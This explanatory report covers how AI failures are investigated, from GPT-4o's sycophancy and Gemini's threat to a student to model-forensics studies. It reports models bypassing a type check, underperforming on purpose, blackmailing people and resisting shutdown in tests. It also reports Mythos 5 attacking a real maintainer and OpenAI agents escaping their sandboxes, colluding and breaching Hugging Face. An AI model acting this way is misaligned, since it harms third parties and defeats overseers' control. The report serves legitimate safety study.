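Zhao and colleagues also used examples to teach a model to mention goblins, whereas OpenAI says the habit began with a reward. The researchers ran only one experiment with reinforcement learning, and it was on a different habit, cheating on coding tests. A model trained under a programmer's prompt cheated in about half of its replies under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat, so habits learned from rewards can evidently spread across prompts too.

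Outsiders could run such tests on ChatGPT's training only if OpenAI released the data and the intermediate models. The research institute Ai2, which publishes the full training process of its Olmo models, argues that open systems let researchers isolate causes by experiment instead of guessing at them afterwards. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, has used Olmo to test whether it could trace a known fault to its source in the training data.

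### Two accounts of the flattering update

OpenAI had explained another unwanted habit a year earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave essentially one cause, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison called that post "relatively thin". Three days later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025) compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

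The longer post listed several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had "likely" amplified the problem. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

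The second account is less definite than the first but much more useful. Other developers can learn from it which changes to watch and how sure OpenAI was about each. But OpenAI gives no rate of sycophancy before or after the update, and no result for a model with any one of the changes removed. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes together. If flattery fell as a result, that is good evidence that the update as a whole caused it, but it does not show which changes were responsible.

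OpenAI's explanation of why it released the update is better supported. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the company released it anyway. These were OpenAI's own procedures and decisions, so it did not have to infer any of this from the model's behaviour.

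### When causes combine

Suppose a flattering reply loses 10 points on a developer's main reward during training, and two changes to the training each give it 6 points. With either change alone, flattery still loses 4 points overall, so training discourages it. With both, it gains 2 points, so training encourages it. Testing each change separately can therefore miss a problem that the two cause together.

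The table gives invented results for such a case.

| Version of the model | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 2% |
| Change A only | 3% |
| Change B only | 3% |
| Both changes | 20% |

Together, A and B raise the rate by 18 percentage points. Removing either one from the final model would eliminate 17 of those points, or 94% of the rise. The attributable shares add up to 189% because most of the rise requires both changes and is counted once for each. The effect measured for A also depends on the order of testing, since A adds one point to the old model but 17 points to a model that already has B.

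Both changes pass a counterfactual test, as several conditions did in the Tempe crash. Naming only one as the cause would be misleading, because another company might then adopt the other and believe it safe. An accurate report would state that the changes caused the rise together and that removing either would prevent most of it.

To establish this for GPT-4o, OpenAI would have needed results for each combination of its changes. The three changes it named allow eight versions of the model, and it said there were other changes. Even three extra versions, each leaving out one of the named changes, would have shown whether the final update's flattery depended on any of them.

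Later research supports some of OpenAI's suspicions about the separate parts. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in commercial use, reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. A model trained directly on those ratings could learn to flatter, so the developers used them only as an extra score when ranking replies.

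Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested several suspected sources of sycophancy, counting agreement as a fault only where the user needed correcting. In three collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. This gives some support to the suspicion that memory contributes to sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no broad evidence in 2025.

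In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one small model using scoring instructions that emphasised selected values such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with instructions that played those values down. Adding this figure to the one for user profiles would not predict their combined effect, because the experiments used different models and did not test the two conditions together.

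### From a rate to a single answer

All this evidence is about how often ChatGPT did something. Woodward would accept that limit for any theory that assigns probabilities, but a user who complains about one reply wants to know about that reply. An attributable share gives a partial answer. After GPT-5.1, there were 275 goblins for every 100 before, so 175 of every 275, or 64%, were extra. If the new model never left out a goblin that the old one would have included, and users' conversations had not changed, there is a 64% chance that any particular goblin would not have appeared with the old model. Under the same assumptions, the chance for a gremlin is 34%, so most gremlins would probably have appeared anyway.

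The figure is much higher for goblins in Nerdy replies. On similar assumptions, the 78 to 1 ratio implies that about 77 of every 78 would not have appeared under another personality. An investigator could confidently blame the personality for one of those goblins, but could not blame the reward with the same confidence, because the ratio also includes the effect of the prompt.

No one outside OpenAI can calculate even roughly what share of ChatGPT's flattery the update caused. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April 2025, and the earlier version presumably flattered people sometimes too. If ChatGPT encouraged a user to make a rash decision that weekend, the user has good reason to suspect the update, but OpenAI's published evidence cannot show that the previous version would have answered differently.

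## A single extreme answer: Gemini's message to a student in 2024

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google had only this one reply to explain, whereas OpenAI could compare how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins under different conditions.

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. He told CBS News that he had been asking how to prevent elder abuse, and according to Information Age, he had just raised the subject of parentless households in the United States. Gemini's reply, which CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* gives in full, opened with "This is for you, human", called him "a stain on the universe" and ended "Please die. Please." Reddy told CBS News that he had used Gemini several times without trouble.

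Google told CBS News that "Large language models can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. It said the reply broke its policies and that it had "taken action to prevent similar outputs from occurring", but did not say what action. According to Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google also posted on X that this appeared to be an "isolated incident specific to this conversation" and that it was still investigating. Google does not appear to have published any findings.

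### What Google's reply explains

Google's statement is probably the clearest example of a low-probability explanation that any AI company has published. The only condition Google cited is that Gemini is a language model, and language models almost never tell students to die. Google also gave no rate for such messages, so its explanation is too vague to test.

"Non-sensical" is also a poor description of the message, which consists of ten short, grammatical sentences on a single theme. Unrelated unlucky draws would more likely have produced gibberish like ChatGPT's in February 2024. More plausibly, a few unlikely tokens began the message and made the rest fairly likely. Google could have tested this by giving Gemini the conversation plus the first hostile sentence and counting how often it continued with abuse. If it did so half the time, chance would account for little more than the opening,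 and Google would still have to explain why Gemini had learned to continue that way.

Niusha Shafiabady, a computing academic, suggested to Information Age that Gemini had produced text based on the theme of the conversation, which was negative. If she is right, the conversation partly caused the message. She had no access to Gemini's records, but her suggestion can be tested.

### One failure among a billion conversations

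Suppose that every conversation has the same probability *p* of producing such a message, independently of the others. As with repeated runs of one input, the chance that at least one of *N* conversations produces one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in 100 million and *N* is a billion, the expected number of messages is ten, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. The values of *p* and *N* are invented, since Google has published neither for Gemini.

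The calculation explains why some user received such a message, but not why Reddy did. The probability for his conversation was still one in 100 million, no matter how many other people were using Gemini. The two questions are easy to confuse because the public heard about his conversation only after it had gone wrong.

By the same figures, about nine other people received a similar message. If all of them had complained, the chance that Google would hear of at most one case is about 1 in 2,000. The description "isolated incident" is therefore hard to reconcile with this rate unless most recipients didn't complain. If Reddy's case really was the only one in a billion conversations, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about one in 40 billion to one in 180 million.

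In practice, the probability differs between conversations. Jones and colleagues allow for this by giving each input its own probability, so that the chance of at least one failure becomes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If 1,000 of the billion conversations each had a 1% chance of producing a threat, and the rest each had a one-in-a-billion chance, we would expect ten threats from the 1,000 and about one from all the others. The overall rate would still be about one in 100 million, but ten of every eleven threats would come from a millionth of the conversations. When probabilities vary this much, a conversation that failed was probably one where failure was unusually likely.

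Angell and colleagues found variation on this scale. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had a 1.4 in 10 million chance of answering harmfully when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings, the estimate was 1.4 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Google therefore had good reason to examine Reddy's conversation before attributing the reply to chance.

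### Turning the reply into a testable claim

Some users tried to reproduce the failure. PPC Land quoted one who said that similar replies appeared "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space" (an extra space at the end of the user's message), and that waiting a while or switching accounts stopped the replies. If these users were re-running Reddy's last question, the threat was not rare in that conversation. But they may have been continuing the conversation after the threat, which is a much weaker test because the conversation already contained Gemini's abuse. PPC Land does not make clear which they did and gives no counts.

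When other users asked Gemini why it had happened, it suggested "a temporary glitch or error in the AI's processing", according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework*. This is not evidence of a cause, since a chatbot can write a plausible explanation without any record of what happened in another run.

Google was much better placed to test its explanation. It could have replayed the conversation up to Reddy's last message thousands of times, with the same version of Gemini, the same settings and the same safety filters, and counted the threats. If it had found five in 1,000 replays, the estimated rate would be 0.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 1.2%. A threat would still be unlikely, but the estimated rate would be 500,000 times the one-in-100-million rate, and something about this conversation would have to account for the difference.

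Engineers could then look for it by removing the trailing space, deleting earlier questions, or asking the last question in a new conversation. Replaying the conversation with the filters switched off would show how many threats the filters normally stop. Investigators also change the context to find out what a model was trying to achieve, which is harder.

For comparison, they would also need the failure rate in ordinary homework conversations that resemble real use. Williams and colleagues predicted rates of forbidden content after release better from simulated ordinary use than from deliberately difficult conversations in six of nine categories.

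The table shows how the results could distinguish between four explanations. The last comes from internet users who suspected Reddy of setting up a hostile custom persona or hiding a message in the conversation, as Al-Sibai reported in *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User*. Google did not blame Reddy.

| Explanation | Result of replaying the conversation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | No more threats than in similar conversations | Changing the wording makes little difference |
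| Something in the conversation | More threats than in similar conversations | The rate falls when engineers remove it |
| A fault in the serving system | No extra threats on a healthy server | Other failures cluster by time or server |
| An instruction planted by the user | Extra threats only with the instruction in place | The full input and account settings contain it |

### When no replay fails

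The replays might produce no threats at all. Google could still report an upper limit on the rate, using what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* replays without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If 20,000 replays produced no threat, for example, the upper limit on the rate would be 3 in 20,000, or about one in 6,700. That would rule out this conversation usually or even occasionally leading to a threat. To show that the rate was as low as one in 100 million, Google would need 300 million replays without a threat, which would take nine and a half years at one replay a second. The limit also assumes that the people or software checking the replies never miss a threat.

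### Estimating rates too small to sample

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates from far fewer runs. One method, importance sampling, makes the failure more common and then corrects for the increase. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely in an altered version of the model, each occurrence in that version counts as a thousandth of a failure in the original.

Angell and colleagues used this method on the replies to a fixed question, so their work is the closest to replaying Reddy's conversation. They changed each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, by adding a pattern associated with harmful replies. With 10 to 20 times fewer replies, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They could not check much smaller estimates, including the 1.4 in 10 million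 for Llama, because their ordinary sampling stopped at 10,000 replies per question. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which Google has for Gemini but outsiders do not. They tested the method only on single questions, whereas Reddy's conversation had many turns.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures that depend on the input. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true rate at which three very small models, run at temperature zero, output a particular token. They then tested methods for estimating rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, with only 65,536 runs per method.

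Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. Another collected the model's activations, split each into two parts and recombined the parts in every possible pairing, which turned 65,536 examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works well only if the two parts are independent. The search methods were the most accurate, followed by recombination. A simpler method based on a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same rate every time.

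Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that do not search. A model might produce an output only for inputs that nobody could feasibly find, and a search would then miss it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, emphasise that search methods often give an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, which a developer could easily mistake for safety. Recombination avoids this problem but tends to give estimates that are too high.

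Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. A probability of one in 100 million, for instance, is the product of eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten. At each step the program keeps the activations closest to producing the rare output, generates more like them, and estimates how many reach the next level. When the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method was more accurate than recombination on two of three small models and about equal on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better. A company checking for threats to users might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

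*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies the same stepwise idea to full-sized models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only their replies, and reports estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. On those two models, however, the failure it studies is excessive length, which is easy to divide into steps because a reply can be slightly too long. A test for threats would need a comparable scale of hostility. The prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, so the probabilities can be used to compare models but do not show how often real users would encounter the behaviour.

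Jones and colleagues tried to forecast the worst inputs in a large deployment from a small test. They measured the failure probability *p* of each test input, took the ten highest, and extrapolated. Their method assumes that −log *p* for the worst inputs shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. If the worst input in 100 has a failure probability of one in 100 million and the worst in 1,000 has one in a million, then −log₁₀ *p* has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of three quarters. The method then forecasts 4.5 for the worst in 10,000, which is a probability of about one in 32,000, and a probability of about one in 2,400 for the worst in 100,000.

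Most of the researchers' tests used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling whole replies but misses other wordings. They also assumed that future inputs would resemble the test inputs. A test made up of requests for poison recipes would therefore be little help in forecasting replies to a student's questions on elder care.

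### Whether chance can be the whole explanation

Google might have done all this work and found nothing unusual about Reddy's conversation. On Jeffrey's view of chance processes, there would then be nothing more to learn about why the threat appeared there. Continuing to look could even do harm, because any conversation has many unusual details, such as its topic, its length or a stray space, and an investigator determined to find a cause can always blame one of them.

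A failure rate of one threat in 100 million conversations would still need an explanation, because sampling alone does not make it inevitable. The rate depends on the text the model learned from, its safety training, how the software draws tokens and what the filters catch, all of which a developer can change. When Google said it had acted to prevent similar replies, it assumed that changes like these could make them less likely.

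A failure rate may result from thousands of small influences in training, none large enough to call a root cause. Google could still report which changes lower the rate and by how much. That would be more useful to the next student than knowing which random draw began the message to Reddy.

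## Re-running an incident to find out why a model acted

Google could have replayed Vidhay Reddy's conversation to count how often Gemini repeated its threat against him. Changing one detail in a replay can also help engineers investigate why a model acted as it did. This matters most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line. An agent that does damage may have misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them.

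*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, calls this kind of investigation model forensics. Its main example is an agent that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the agent was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the agent was trying to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive protections.

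### Misalignment and mistake

The post's two main definitions come from Shah and colleagues. A bad action is misalignment if the AI system knew it violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

The word "knew" is hard to apply to a language model. The post credits the researcher Jack Lindsey with warning that a model may be "split-brained", meaning that one part of its computation produces an action while another represents a negative judgement of that action. The researchers therefore use "motivation" to mean any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations, whether or not it resembles a human desire.

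Intention is easier to test than knowledge. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Ward and colleagues, on which an agent intended an outcome if it would have been equally satisfied with a different course of action had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. If the assistant would have just answered the question about breakfast had the hotel's booking system been certain to remove the second booking itself, then it cancelled the parents' room with the intention of removing that booking. The cancellation may also have been a mistake, if the assistant treated the booking as a duplicate that the guest would be glad to lose.

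### Hypotheses and predictions

*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, sets out a two-step protocol. Investigators read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about why it acted. They then change the prompt or the environment and check whether its behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. The researchers practised on six simulated tasks in which models did something worrying. They had no record of the models' true motives to check their answers against, so they relied on agreement between independent experiments.

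In an earlier study, *Why did my model do that*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking money from investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning about this to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero.

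That result showed which document mattered but not why. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several suspected motives together. When they varied the recipient, Kimi warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. A model concerned only with human rights should have warned the reporter and the regulator at least as often as the board, so the recipient's financial stake in the company probably mattered too.

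Experiments like these need enough runs to distinguish an effect from chance. Anthropic's automated system for explaining odd model behaviour tests each change to a prompt on 30 responses. If the true rate of the behaviour is 50%, that sample gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, which is enough to find a dominant cause but not a minor one. Anthropic judges the explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model will do after further changes. An incident report could meet the same standard by stating which changes should stop the failure and which should make no difference.

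### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

The post describes one case from the paper, in which the researchers asked a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to improve type checking in a software library. A type checker is a program that finds mismatched kinds of data, such as text where a number should be. Kimi had to set up the checker to run automatically whenever someone tried to commit a change (record it in the project's history), and then commit a small marker file. But the library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or bypass the check, which its instructions did not allow. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

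The model's chain of thought often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". It also contained claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers therefore had to distinguish a tendency to avoid effort from a mistaken belief that the model should leave the errors alone.

If Kimi was lazy, it should use fewer workarounds when there was less work to avoid. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the workaround rate fell smoothly. This result could also come from a mistake, because a model might reasonably think that fixing five errors is part of a small task and fixing hundreds is not. But if Kimi believed that, it should sometimes have said so when asked about another assistant doing the same task, and it never said that the assistant should leave the errors.

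The third-person test has a weakness, because the judgement a model gives when asked about another assistant may differ from the judgement that influenced its own action. In another experiment, reported in a reader's comment on *Why did my model do that*, Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked immediately afterwards, but never when asked about the same act in the third person.

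The researchers next tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. If it knew, they expected it to hide what it had done. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would find it. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing the errors. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that "we could easily be wrong".

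They had good reason to be cautious, because Kimi may have suspected a test, failed to understand the choice of reviews, or been willing to cut a corner but not to conceal it. Suppose this test would show a cover-up 40% of the time if Kimi knew it was violating the user's intent, and never if it made a mistake. Seeing no cover-up would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.6, which would lower an investigator's probability of misalignment from 50% to only 38%. If the test instead revealed 95% of knowing violations, the probability would fall to 5%. Investigators can measure their test's sensitivity by giving it to a model they have instructed to cheat and counting how often it chooses the narrow review.

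Kimi usually did not take the shortcut, so laziness did not make it likely. The researchers can still be confident that laziness played a part, because how often Kimi took the shortcut changed with the amount of effort required.

### Blackmail and resistance to shutdown

Some models have blackmailed people in simulated offices when threatened with deletion, which many readers took as a sign of self-preservation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports an experiment by Hopman and colleagues on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model. The prompt included an instruction to consider what the model's situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, blackmail fell from 86% of runs to 18%.

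The instruction therefore accounts for about 79% of the blackmail in that test, and it turned an improbable act into a probable one. This result does not settle the motive, because an instruction to think about its goals might have prompted the model to protect itself. Macar and colleagues tested the motive more directly and found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. Neither finding explains the remaining 18% rate, which would be alarming in a real office. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests with later models.

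In another experiment, models solving mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the instructions made clear that the shutdown did, the resistance disappeared. This is stronger evidence of a benign cause than the blackmail result, since a model determined to keep running should have continued to resist. It does not exclude a weak preference for running that a clear instruction could override.

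Both original tests made it hard to infer a motive, because the shutdown test lacked clear priorities and the blackmail test contained a strong hint towards blackmail. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends instructions with one clear interpretation, no hints that push the model towards the behaviour being tested, and a realistic setting.

### Why alarming acts often have benign causes

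Investigators cannot identify a model's motive from its action alone, because several motives can produce the same action. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, notes that a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions, a misunderstanding or something unusual about the situation. Investigators may also not think of the true motive, because it may not be one a person would have.

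In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, testers planted false, defamatory material about Anthropic in the model's web search results, and the model made up different results instead of reporting the material. This looked like deception to protect Anthropic. When Anthropic looked more closely, it found that the model had treated the material as an attempt to manipulate it with planted text, which its training had taught it to ignore. In a different test, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly at mathematics after reading a document about what would happen if it scored too well. It had often interpreted the document as an instruction to underperform.

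The post lists ten cases of this kind, including the blackmail and shutdown experiments. The researchers chose them to show that benign explanations exist, so the list cannot be used to estimate how likely the next incident is to have one. In a related criticism of research on deception and similar behaviour, *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that vague concepts and weak causal tests lead researchers to read too much into what models do.

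Some of the explanations are also less reassuring than the word "benign" suggests. Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks using aggressive methods that users would not have approved of, and Anthropic attributed this to an excessive drive to finish the user's task. A model with that drive may still know that the user would object. In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking copied test answers into a prompt that it was supposed to improve for general use. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers inferred poor judgement, but a model that expected someone to read its notes might also have stopped.

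### When the benign explanation fails

Investigators can accept a harmless explanation too readily. Developers have commercial reasons to prefer one, and a capable, misaligned model would probably misbehave where it had a plausible excuse. Investigators who try enough changes to the prompt will also usually find one that reduces the bad behaviour, and can then blame the behaviour on confusing wording in the original prompt.

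Using AI models as investigators may add to the problem. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared how a language model and people explained the behaviour of human whistleblowers. The model attributed less malice. It named a competitive motive in 0 to 1% of cases by default, and in 55 to 93% when the story mentioned a grudge. The study concerned human motives, but a similar tendency would be a serious defect in an automated investigator of AI incidents, where nobody points out a possible motive in advance.

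AISI tested a benign explanation after a real incident in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was attempting a hacking exercise for the institute when it attacked uninvolved people. It submitted a malicious change to a program that one of them maintained, and created fake accounts to pressure that person to accept it. In its reasoning, it called these people "personas", which suggested that it had mistaken them for simulated characters.

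If that mistake explained the attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from its summary of its work just before it submitted the malicious change, with simulated tools and no internet access. They added statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harm real people. It still attacked in every run with 16 additions.

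When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That estimate is rough (the 95% interval is about 3% to 31%), but the rate is much lower than in the earlier runs. Because a direct prohibition usually stopped the attack and information about the victim did not, the results give little support to the claim that a false belief about the victim caused it.

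Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file is weak evidence that the maintainer was an AI. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it came from training that favours completing tasks, though they describe their evidence for that cause as indirect.

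The attack does not clearly fit either definition. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked, which suggests misalignment, but this does not prove that the recognition affected its reasoning while it worked. A report on such a case should describe the gap between the model's answers and its actions, because writing that "the model believed the target was simulated" would hide that gap.

### The chain of thought as testimony

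Model forensics depends on reading the chain of thought, but the text may not describe what caused the action. For example, Kimi K2.5 mentioned its most influential reason for warning investors less often than that reason's effect would suggest. Investigators can test the influence of written reasons by deleting sentences and letting the model continue. The comment on *Why did my model do that* describes one such test, in which removing sentences where DeepSeek R1 identified itself with an earlier copy lowered its rate of deception from 46.9% to 33%. Those sentences had some influence, but most of the deception did not depend on them.

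Missing reasoning is also hard to interpret. In re-runs of the July incident across several models, Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about real-world harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. In the other runs, the models may not have considered harm, or may have considered it without writing it down. Training can also change what models reveal. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that models trained on descriptions of chain-of-thought monitors learned to evade the monitors.

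Questioning a model after an incident gives mixed results. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) found that models made harmful by fine-tuning tended to describe themselves as harmful, and changed their descriptions after further training corrected their behaviour. But for *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country, that the models did not admit to when asked directly, so a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks such a behaviour.

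A chain of thought is still the best available source of hypotheses. The post credits the researcher Rohin Shah with the argument that even if other tools could answer any yes-or-no question about a model, investigators would still need its readable reasoning to know which questions to ask. To confirm a hypothesis, they can use evidence that does not depend on the model's own account. Researchers at OpenAI compare the internal activity behind replies that show a behaviour with that behind replies that do not, starting from the same text. They then alter that activity to see whether the behaviour changes.

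### What investigators need to have saved

None of this is possible unless the developer can recreate the incident. The developer needs the records that would make up an AI system's flight recorder, as well as the results that each tool returned, a snapshot of the files at the time of the incident, and continued access to the same version of the model. The monitoring that flags incidents must also raise few false alarms, because each investigation takes a lot of work.

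Even complete records may not be enough to re-run an incident in which the model dealt with live websites or people. Investigators can have another language model simulate their responses, as AISI did, but the model under investigation may notice the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of their re-runs of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

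The starting point of a re-run also limits what it can explain. AISI resumed the task when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change, and from there the attack was nearly certain. Those runs can help explain why the model carried on, but not why it chose that target. To find the decisive step, investigators can restart from earlier and earlier points and look for where the failure rate jumps.

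If a failure hardly ever recurs, investigators may have to make it more common. Goodfire's *Model Diff Amplification* describes a method for failures that appear after a model is updated. It exaggerates the difference between the old and new versions' token probabilities, so that a reply that normally occurs once in a million samples can appear after far fewer samples. This can reveal what the update encourages, but the amplified rate is not the real rate, and the method requires both versions of the model.

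When investigators cannot recreate an incident, they can still build similar situations. Järviniemi and colleagues also did this, using 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later Opus 5 in 1%. The July attack was therefore not unusual behaviour for Mythos 5. The low rate for Opus 5 is harder to interpret, because Anthropic's newer models more often recognised the exercises as tests of their alignment and may have behaved better as a result.

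## OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face: two reports compared

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Outside investigators could later read what the agents had written as they worked, but could not re-run the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) included a question that many outsiders had about the model: "How did it rationalize its behavior?" On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked with METR on the investigation.

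### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents that caused the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest, about 5% by METR's count, ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

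The sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages, and some agents discovered they could use it to leave messages for each other. They used these messages to share ideas for cheating on the tests. They also reached the internet through the service and found working login details for Hugging Face accounts. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the company's systems and copied private code and some data. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

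### How the two reports differ

Both reports rely on OpenAI's records, but they cover different periods and ask different questions.

| | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July |
| Main evidence | Its own systems' records and reviews of millions of training and test runs | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
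| Causes in training | Examined | Outside the agreed scope |
| Tests that changed a condition | Preliminary tests of production settings | None on the main model |
| Agents' motive | To find solutions | Mainly to understand the scoring |

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Agreement between the two reports is useful but limited support for a claim, because an error in OpenAI's records could affect both.

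### "A rare and unexpected confluence of events"

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it names are impossible tasks in ExploitGym, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that led other agents away from their goals. OpenAI's own chronology makes it hard to accept that this confluence was either rare or unexpected.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did at the time |
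|---|---|---|
| 8 May | In training, one agent could not complete its task offline and tried to reach the internet through the package service | No response reported |
| 12 and 13 May | Agents left notes asking each other for missing files, and the notes grew into a message board | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and some wrote to Hugging Face with other people's login details | At about this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
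| 26 June | Agents in ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service | After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy use by agents put the service out of action | Staff investigated, rebuilt the service and closed some routes into it |
| 7 and 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new board | Cybersecurity tests had resumed on 7 July |

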